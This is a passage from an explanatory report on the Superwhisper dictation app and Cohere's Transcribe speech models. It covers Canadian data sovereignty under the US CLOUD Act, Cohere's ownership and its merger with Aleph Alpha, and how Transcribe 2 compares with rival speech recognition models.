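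Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) treats this as a serious loss of sovereignty. It cites a Microsoft executive who testified under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French government data in Microsoft's cloud would never go to American authorities without French permission. Others are less worried, and Mondaq says it is still an open question whether the Act justifies making data sovereignty a priority.

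Canada and the United States have been negotiating an agreement under the Act since 2022. Lawfare argues for one, citing Britain's experience that such an agreement helps police investigate terrorism, fraud and extortion. Balsillie Papers calls for the talks to be suspended, arguing that an agreement would speed up access the Americans already have and bypass the treaty process in which one government asks another for evidence.

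Canadian law could change too. Research by the Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, cited in Policy Options (2026), suggests that Bill C-22, which deals with official access to data, could open personal data to American police even when a Canadian company holds it. In November the bill was before a Senate committee, where the law professor Michael Geist testified. Geist (2026) adds that the US government uses trade policy to press countries that try to move their data out of its reach. If these critics are right, a Canadian-owned cloud offers less protection than its customers might expect. This concern doesn't apply to audio that never reaches a provider, because the provider has no recording to hand over.

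### One email, processed two ways

Suppose a civil servant in Ottawa dictates an email about the bids for a government contract. In the local setup, Transcribe writes the text and Superwhisper's small language model, S1-mini, tidies it on the same laptop. In the other setup, Transcribe still runs locally, but a cloud language model tidies the text.

| | Everything local | Local speech model, cloud rewriting |
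|---|---|---|
| Where the software processes the email | On the laptop | The audio on the laptop, the transcript on a server |
| Who can receive a legal demand for the content | The civil servant or the department | Also Superwhisper, its hosting company or the model's provider |
| Whose law applies | Canadian | Canadian and probably American |
| Who maintains the models | Cohere and Superwhisper | Cohere and the cloud model's provider |

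Superwhisper's cloud services rely largely on American companies. Its *Privacy Policy* names Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Vercel as its hosting and infrastructure companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the model providers. The policy doesn't say which country the servers are in, though their location would make little difference to US authorities' power to demand data under the CLOUD Act.

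Superwhisper may itself be subject to American orders to hand over data. The company behind the app is SuperUltra, Inc., and Superwhisper's *Terms of Service* (2026) puts disputes with users under Delaware law and in Delaware courts. The terms don't say whether SuperUltra is incorporated in Delaware, as many technology companies are, and a contract clause doesn't settle which country's police can demand data. The clause does show that the "Canadian app" has a legal connection to the United States that the July announcement left out.

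Superwhisper's retention policy limits the practical risk. The company says its own cloud models process text in memory and keep none of it after the request, so there would be no email to disclose if an order arrived the next day. The order could still cover account details and up to three months of records about requests, including the time taken, the model and the number of words. Even a user who keeps everything local has an account with an email address and a purchase history. For business customers, the company also keeps statistics on the number and length of recordings and the apps people dictated in, but not the content.

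If the department's email runs on Microsoft's or Google's servers, an American company holds the message once the civil servant sends it, even though the text was produced on the laptop.

### Why a Canadian supplier could matter

The best argument for buying Canadian is that it reduces dependence on foreign models, rather than that it protects the privacy of a single email. The national strategy warns that such dependence can give other countries leverage, especially in sensitive government or defence work. A public body has more influence over a supplier in Toronto, which operates under Canadian law and wants the government's business. For example, the strategy promises that federal AI systems will work equally well in English and French, so if a speech model struggled with Quebec French, Cohere would have a stronger reason than Nvidia to fix it.

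Domestic suppliers also keep skills and income in Canada. According to the strategy, nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters elsewhere. Engineers who learn to build speech models in Toronto can later start companies there or teach others. The partnership probably brings Cohere little direct income, since Transcribe is free.

Open weights also protect a department against losing access to Transcribe. A cloud provider can withdraw a model overnight, by choice or on a government's orders, but nobody can withdraw a copy already on the department's computers. The Apache 2.0 licence allows the department to modify the model or hire someone else to maintain it. The strategy likewise says that open-source AI reduces dependence on a few closed platforms.

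This security covers the model but not the app. Superwhisper can disable a licence, even a "lifetime" one, if the customer breaks its terms, and can end lifetime licences if it discontinues the product. Someone who lost access could run Cohere's original files in another program, such as hyprwhspr, but without Superwhisper's modes and vocabulary feature.

### The same privacy with Parakeet

Superwhisper users in Canada could already keep their audio in the country before the app offered Cohere's Transcribe, by using a local model such as Nvidia's Parakeet. Nvidia is an American company, but Parakeet runs on the user's device, as Transcribe does. Superwhisper promises that audio and transcripts never leave the device with any local model.

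The choice between local and cloud processing matters far more for privacy than the choice between a Canadian and an American speech model. If the civil servant replaced Transcribe with Parakeet, only the company maintaining the speech model would change. The processing would still happen in the same place, under the same law. Replacing S1-mini with a cloud model would send the text to a server and probably expose it to American law, even if Transcribe still did the transcription.

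Open weights aren't specifically Canadian either. Nvidia can't delete the copies of Parakeet that people have downloaded, any more than Cohere can delete theirs.

Users could still reasonably distrust foreign software, but the speech model is an odd thing to distrust first, because a file of weights can't open a network connection by itself. The app can, and its code isn't public, so users depend more on Superwhisper's honesty than on Cohere's or Nvidia's. They can partly test the app's privacy claim by disconnecting from the internet and dictating.

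Transcribe helps privacy indirectly. It made fewer errors than Parakeet in Superwhisper's tests, which gives people less reason to switch to a cloud model. An equally accurate model from Nvidia would have the same effect.

### The foreign parts

"End to end" is the hardest part of the claim to defend. Every computer that runs the app has an operating system from Apple, Microsoft or another foreign developer, and that system has access to the microphone and the screen. The chips are foreign too. According to the strategy, almost all graphics processors are made outside Canada. On Macs, Transcribe runs through Apple's MLX library, and iPhone users get the app from Apple's App Store. Cohere distributes the weights through Hugging Face, an American company, and based the model's design largely on research from Nvidia and Google.

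Some of these dependencies matter more than others. Apple could remove the app from its store or break it with a system update, but Nvidia can't take back research it has already published. The dependence on Hugging Face is mostly a convenience, because a Canadian company could copy the weights to its own server.

Dictation apps for ordinary computers can't avoid all foreign technology, and the Canadian government doesn't ask them to. Its "build-partner-buy" approach calls for building key capabilities in Canada where possible, and otherwise working with allies or buying what is on the market. By that standard, a Toronto app with a Toronto model is a reasonable example of Canadian AI, though a fully Canadian stack would also need a Canadian computer.

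### Cohere's owners and the Aleph Alpha agreement

Cohere's investors come from several countries. On October 29, Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion and would value the company at C$35.7 billion. Dina reports that Schwarz Group, a German retailer, leads the round with US$600 million. The other investors include the Canadian government, the Canadian firms Bell Ventures and Inovia Capital, Nvidia, and Prosperity7 Ventures, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. Nvidia therefore owns part of Cohere, whose model Superwhisper plans to use instead of Nvidia's.

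If the round reaches its target at that valuation, the new money will buy about a fifth of Cohere:

7 / 35.7 ≈ 19.6%

The Canadian government's maximum investment would buy about 4.5% of the company. These percentages don't show who controls it, because shares can carry different voting rights. Owning shares also doesn't give an investor access to what people dictate on their laptops.

The agreement with Aleph Alpha affects the all-Canadian claim more. Aleph Alpha is a German AI company that started as a rival to OpenAI. Mukherjee and Pasquini report that it later gave up building large language models to focus on specialised business software. The two companies announced in April 2026 that they would combine, three months before Superwhisper called its product fully Canadian. They present the deal as a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha.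 The German newspaper Handelsblatt, cited by Mukherjee and Pasquini, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Schwarz Group has also invested in Aleph Alpha.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement on September 16. Cohere says the combined company will keep its name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that the deal still needed regulatory approval and that the companies expected to complete it later in the year. They had not announced its completion by early December.

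Cohere has made promises to both Canada and Germany. As part of the October investment, it plans to keep its headquarters in Canada, according to Prime Minister Mark Carney, and to spend about US$1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. For the German deal, Cohere (2026) advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and described the combined company as Canadian-German. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, also promised "a Canadian-German champion" on stage in Montréal.

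The March model can still fairly be called Canadian, since Cohere released it before announcing the deal. The label will fit later versions less well, because once the deal closes, Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become Cohere's chief research officer and research will continue in both Canada and Germany. The Canadian government has encouraged this kind of cooperation. In February 2026 it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to share AI models and infrastructure, on the view that middle-sized countries can't match the largest American and Chinese companies alone. Buyers who mainly want an alternative to those companies lose nothing if Cohere becomes partly German, but a department that wants a supplier answerable only to Canada would have to read the governance terms first.

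## August to December 2026: rival models and Transcribe 2

When Superwhisper added Transcribe in July, it became the most accurate local model in the app by the company's own tests. Over the next three months, five other companies released new speech recognition models. In December, Cohere released Transcribe 2, which makes about 30% fewer errors than the original on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

### New cloud models

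Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on August 26 (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, 2026). Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2 on September 3.

The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), slightly overstates its evidence. The model ranked first on FLEURS, a public collection of people reading sentences aloud, with an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages. But it ranked second for accuracy on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The speed claim is better supported, as Artificial Analysis found the model seven times as fast as ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, one of the cloud models in Superwhisper.

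Microsoft charges $0.10 per hour of audio until the end of the year. This weakens one argument for local transcription, which is that it avoids server costs. Someone who dictates for half an hour every working day would use about ten hours a month. That would cost $1, a small part of the $8.49 a month that a subscriber pays for Superwhisper's Pro plan.

MAI-Transcribe-2 also labels speakers, timestamps each word, detects the language, handles mixed-language speech and accepts a list of names to listen for. The March version of Transcribe does none of these reliably. But Microsoft offers its model through online services, so companies that forbid employees to send recordings to an outside server can't use it.

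On September 18, SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, released a model that can transcribe people while they are still talking. *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) reports that the model came first for accuracy among the 32 live models that Artificial Analysis ranks.

### Wispr's test on real dictation

Wispr, the maker of Wispr Flow, tested its new model on real dictation, which the Open ASR Leaderboard doesn't include. Wispr's *Canto* (2026), published on September 17, describes a test set of 10 hours of English that more than 2,300 people dictated into the app. Wispr picked the recordings at random across applications and uses, and compared each model's output with a human transcript.

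Ten hours is about 90,000 words at an ordinary speaking speed, and at most 16 seconds per person on average. A sample that large, with so many voices, should distinguish models that differ by about half a percentage point. Wispr also kept the test speakers out of the training set, so Canto couldn't have learned their voices.

Wispr compared Canto with models from Google, OpenAI, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, and Canto had the lowest error rate. Wispr then built a harder 3-hour test set with traffic, wind, music, other people talking, whispering and very short messages, and also tested on three public collections.

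| Test | Speech | Canto's position |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dictation | 10 hours, random sample | First |
| Difficult dictation | 3 hours, all conditions | Second to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Difficult: noisy | Traffic, wind, other voices | Behind Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Difficult: low volume | Whispered or distant speech | Tied for first |
| Difficult: short | One or two words | Tied for first |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | Tied for first |
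| FLEURS and Common Voice | Mostly prepared sentences | Not first in either |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much larger general-purpose model from Google, and Wispr considers it too slow for live dictation.

Wispr ran the test itself, on recordings from its own app. Using different speakers for training and testing doesn't remove the advantage of training on similar messages dictated into the same app. Canto's weaker results on FLEURS and Common Voice are consistent with that advantage, although the other companies may have tuned their models to public datasets. The recordings also came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and people who dictate medical notes or contracts are probably less likely to agree.

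The comparison included no model from Cohere, Nvidia or ElevenLabs, so it doesn't show whether Wispr Flow is more accurate than Superwhisper with Transcribe. It is still the closest published test to everyday dictation. Superwhisper would struggle to build a similar test because its app keeps recordings on users' devices, and it would have to ask them to send in their audio.

Messages of one or two words had the highest error rates in the comparison, and this probably applies to every model. One reason is that a single mistake in a two-word message is an error rate of 50%. Another is that the model has no surrounding sentence to help it choose between words that sound alike. Superwhisper's users had already seen a similar problem with Parakeet, which sometimes invents text when the recording is a single word.

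Canto's training differs from what Cohere has described for Transcribe. Both companies trained their models to predict each correct token in a human transcript. Wispr then added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several complete transcripts of the same recording and a program scores each one. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares every score with the others in its group. In its usual form:

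advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four attempts score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 and the advantages are about +0.8, +0.8, 0 and −1.6. Training makes the first two transcripts more likely and the last one less likely. The benefit is that the model learns from whole transcripts it generated, including places where one wrong word led to another. In ordinary training, it is always given the correct text up to the next word.

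### Nvidia's large model and the cheap local apps

On October 28, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which has open weights but is not a replacement for Parakeet. It joins an audio encoder to a language model that uses about 4.3 billion of its about 30 billion parameters for each token, according to TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026). It transcribes recordings of up to an hour in 40 languages. Users can instruct it in writing to transcribe, translate, label the speakers or answer a question about the recording, and can supply names and terms in advance.

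All 30 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though the model uses only some of them at a time. At 4 bits each, they take up about 15 GB, compared with 1.3 GB for Superwhisper's version of Transcribe. Nvidia's official examples use a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. On high-end gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, Nvidia supports only the 4-bit version, according to *NVIDIA, 40개 언어 받아쓰기와 화자 구분, 번역을 한 모델로 처리하는 Nemotron 3.5* (2026), published on a Korean developers' forum. A hospital could run the model on its own server to transcribe meetings, but it is too large for dictating emails on an ordinary laptop.

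Nvidia also published Granary v2, a catalogue of labelled speech covering 463,062 hours in 48 languages. That is nearly as much audio as Cohere used for the March model, whose sources Cohere keeps private. Coverage is uneven, with only about nine hours of Korean.

On laptops, Superwhisper competed with small apps built on Parakeet. Dict, a Mac app, costs a one-time $9.99 after a 14-day trial. Birchtree Productions' *Buy Dict* lists two speech recognition options, Apple's own and Parakeet, both of which run on the Mac. Dict can also remove "um", keep the corrected version when speakers change their minds, and copy the spelling of names already on the screen. The clean-up features use Apple's built-in AI, so Birchtree didn't have to supply a language model. Superwhisper's one-time price is $249.99, 25 times as much, but it includes cloud models, meeting features and apps for other systems.

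FluidVoice, a free Mac app, offers both Parakeet and Transcribe. *github altic-dev/FluidVoice v1.5.12* added Parakeet Flash, an English-only model that transcribes while the user is still speaking. Makers of such apps pay nothing for Parakeet or Transcribe, so Superwhisper has little reason to charge more for the speech model alone.

### Transcribe 2 and Nano

Cohere released two models on December 7. Transcribe 2 has 2 billion parameters, like the March model, and Transcribe 2 Nano has 450 million. Cohere again published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, and also offered the models through its own cloud service and to customers of North, its workplace platform.

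The table's leaderboard scores and speeds come from Faisal's *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (2026). The table also includes results from Cohere's model card, as summarised in *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026) by Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows open-weight models.

| | March model | Transcribe 2 Nano | Transcribe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
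| Parameters | 2 billion | 450 million | 2 billion |
| English WER, Open ASR Leaderboard | 6.26% | 5.22% | 4.39% |
| Errors in a 150-word email at that rate | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Average error rate in 14 languages, FLEURS | – | 4.51% | 2.99% |
| Invented text on audio without speech, HushBench | – | 0.61% | 0.00% |
| RTFx in batches, Nvidia H200 | – | Over 20,000 | Over 8,700 |

The March model scores 6.26% here, rather than its original 5.42%, because the leaderboard has changed its tests since March. On the current tests, Transcribe 2 is first among open models and third overall, behind two commercial services. Its 1.87-point improvement is much larger than both the differences of a tenth of a point that separated the leaders in March and the roughly 0.1 points that a model could gain on average by copying the mistakes in VoxPopuli's official transcripts.

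Nano may matter more for dictation. It has less than a quarter of the March model's parameters but makes about a sixth fewer errors. It is also smaller than Parakeet, which has about 600 million parameters. If Superwhisper compressed Nano as heavily as it compressed Transcribe, the download would be about 0.3 GB, compared with nearly 0.5 GB for Parakeet v3.

Nano's 5.22% and the 6.32% that Parakeet v3 scored in March come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. But both models have been compared with the March model. Parakeet v3 was 0.9 points behind it on the old tests, and Nano is 1 point ahead of it on the new ones. If the first gap is about the same on the new tests, Nano leads Parakeet v3 by roughly 2 points.

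The FLEURS averages are also hard to compare. Cohere reports an average error rate of 2.99% for Transcribe 2 across 14 languages, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Microsoft reports 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2 across 60 languages, including many with little training data.

Cohere says that Transcribe 2 also leads Treble Technologies' far-field leaderboard, where hidden recordings make tuning harder.

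### The new design

Faisal attributes the lower error rate to a redesigned architecture. The architecture Local Model Watch outlines is still close to the March model's, with the same kind of spectrogram, a Fast Conformer encoder and a light transformer decoder.

The clearest addition in Transcribe 2 is two timestamp heads, which are small output layers that use the larger network's results to find when each word was spoken. The model produces the text and the times from a single pass through the encoder. It can also do forced alignment, which means finding the times of the words in an existing transcript.

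The times have a resolution of 10 milliseconds. In the March model, one encoder frame covers 80 milliseconds, so if Transcribe 2 kept that spacing, the heads must locate the edges of words within a frame.

None of this explains why the model gets more words right. Timestamp heads don't select the words, and better training data could account for much of the improvement.

### What happened to the July model's limits

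With the March model, the user or the app had to specify the language. Transcribe 2 can detect it automatically, and users can still set it by hand. Superwhisper added its own language detection for Transcribe in August, so its users may notice little difference unless Transcribe 2's detection is more reliable.

The new model also handles speech that mixes languages, though Local Model Watch limits the claim to clips of four seconds or more, which is about ten words. A bilingual speaker who dictates a paragraph should benefit, but a message like "merci, see you at three" may be too short.

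Word timestamps are now built in, so an app can link each word of a meeting to its place in the recording, for example to play back a doubtful phrase. Faisal reports that Cohere has formally evaluated the timestamps' precision only in English, French and Dutch.

Cohere has also addressed the March model's tendency to transcribe a fan or a hum as words. On HushBench, which tests audio without speech, Transcribe 2 produced no false text and Nano's rate was 0.61%. Transcribe 2 may still produce false text occasionally. If the test had 1,000 clips, a true rate of up to about 0.3% could easily result in no failures. Superwhisper's silence removal therefore remains a useful precaution, especially with Nano.

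Transcribe 2 doesn't label speakers, so an app has to run a separate model that divides the recording by voice, as Superwhisper does for meetings. The timestamps make it easier to combine the two results. If the second model finds that another person spoke from 12.4 to 15 seconds, the app can assign that person every word between those times.

Transcribe 2 also still lacks live transcription, because it processes complete recordings. Cohere's changes to vLLM, a program that serves models to many users, offer a partial substitute. A voice detector cuts the incoming sound at pauses, and the model transcribes each segment as it ends, so text appears a phrase at a time instead of word by word. The guide *local dictation*, written for users of the note-taking app Obsidian, suggests local models such as Parakeet for live dictation, and Cohere Transcribe, also run locally, for files or dictation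 in batches. Superwhisper has its own live option, S1 Realtime, which it extended to English in November, but that is a cloud service.

Cohere still supports only 14 languages, fewer than some rivals, and the new capabilities it lists don't include a way to supply names for the model to listen for, as Microsoft offers. Dictation apps will probably have to keep correcting names themselves.

### Verbatim and clean transcripts

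Transcribe 2 has a setting for how closely the text follows the speech. If someone says, "Um, we, we should send it on Thursday," verbatim mode keeps the "um" and the repeated "we", while clean mode produces "We should send it on Thursday."

People who dictate emails nearly always want the clean version. Superwhisper has removed fillers such as "um" since March, but an app that edits finished text can use only the words. A speech model can also use the sound, including the pause after a false start, so it may be better at telling an accidental "we, we" from a deliberate "very, very". Cohere's setting could also reduce the need for a second model to tidy the transcript. That would save memory and, for people who use a cloud language model, keep more of their text on the device.

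Clean mode replaces only part of that second step. Cohere says it removes fillers and repetitions. Handling a spoken correction or formatting a list still takes a language model such as S1-mini.

Verbatim mode suits interviews, court testimony and research on speech, where a hesitation can be evidence. Some official transcripts keep repeated words, so a model's error rate on the same recording can depend on the mode, and a fair comparison has to state it.

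### Why 8,700 times real time is not a laptop speed

At 8,700 times real time, Transcribe 2 would finish a ten-second message in about one thousandth of a second. Nobody will see that on a laptop, because the figure measures how much audio a large processor gets through when it has many recordings to work on at once:

RTFx = number of recordings × length of each / total time

If an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, took 1.15 seconds to transcribe 1,000 ten-second recordings together, its RTFx would be about 8,700, but each user would still wait 1.15 seconds.

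Batches are efficient because the processor has to fetch the decoder's parameters from memory for every token, and one fetch can serve hundreds of recordings in a batch. A person dictating has only one recording, so the processor spends much of its time fetching parameters. The H200 also reads memory about 40 times as fast as Apple's M4, according to the manufacturers' specifications.

Nvidia's figures for Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe show the difference between batch speed and single-recording speed on one machine. TrustList gives its top batch speed as 2,238 times real time. A single 30-second recording takes 0.13 seconds, which is about 230 times real time, or a tenth of the batch speed. The gap was also large for the March version of Transcribe, which had an RTFx of 525 on the leaderboard's hardware. In Superwhisper on an M4, it took a median of 0.45 seconds for clips of 8 to 15 seconds, or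 about 25 times real time.

The batch speeds suggest that Nano will be faster than Transcribe 2 on a laptop, but they don't show by how much. Nano has less than a quarter of Transcribe 2's parameters, yet it is only about 2.3 times as fast on the H200. It would be more useful to measure how long people wait for one short message on a specific laptop model, in the app they use.

### Early user tests

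Users began reporting results on the discussion site Hacker News as soon as the models came out. Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2オープンウェイト公開* (2026) summarises the thread. Several people had run the models on MacBooks and liked them, and some found Nano about as good as the full-size version. They said the models handled fast speech, quiet speech and technical terms, including "Gödel", with its umlaut, and the programming language C++, which Parakeet had often mistranscribed. The new model wrote C++ as "C plus plus", so a programmer would still want a rule that replaces the words with the symbols.

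The worst report came from someone who transcribes police and fire radio with Whisper Large v3. On recordings the user had labelled by hand, Transcribe 2 made about twice as many errors as Whisper. Radio speech is clipped, noisy and full of codes and place names, and it has a narrower range of frequencies than a laptop microphone records. Cohere's training data may have included little of it, and the user hoped a later version would include more. Another commenter, who needed fast and accurate transcription in a specialised field, also found the results disappointing compared with an unmodified Whisper Large v3.

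These are individual tests with no published recordings, and they don't invalidate a leaderboard average. But they show that Whisper can still be the better choice for some audio, even though it is well behind on that average. Someone with unusual recordings can check which model works better by transcribing a few minutes by hand and comparing the result with each model's output.

Some commenters worried about plausible mistakes, which are harder to notice than the repeated phrases Whisper often produces when it fails. Cohere's HushBench score doesn't show how common such mistakes are in recordings of speech, because the test covers only audio in which nobody speaks. Other commenters asked how Transcribe 2 compared with newer cloud models, including ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2.5, an update released around the same time.

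### Transcribe 2 in Superwhisper

In its announcement, Cohere invites people to use Transcribe 2 in their dictation apps and names Superwhisper, Handy and Spokenly. Faisal reports that all three supported it within a day of the release.

Superwhisper doesn't appear to have published which version of Transcribe 2 it offers or on what terms. Its last release before the launch was 3.5.1 on November 30, and Releasebot's *Superwhisper Release Notes* (2026) lists no new Cohere model for that release. Cohere refers only to "Transcribe 2", which could mean the 2-billion-parameter model, Nano or both. The level of compression is also unknown.

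The March model requires the Pro plan, and the new one probably does too. Memory shouldn't be an obstacle for people who already use Transcribe. Local Model Watch lists the new model's 16-bit file at 4 GB, about the same as before. Superwhisper also reduced the app's memory use with local models on November 19, two weeks after fixing a crash that affected Cohere's model.

James said in July that Parakeet remained the default download only because it covered more languages. That reason still applies, because Nano covers the same 14 languages as the March model. Nano would otherwise be a natural candidate to replace Parakeet, as it is smaller and probably more accurate.

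In July, Superwhisper could present Cohere's model as the product of a partnership between two Toronto companies, but in December, Cohere named two competing apps in the same sentence as Superwhisper.
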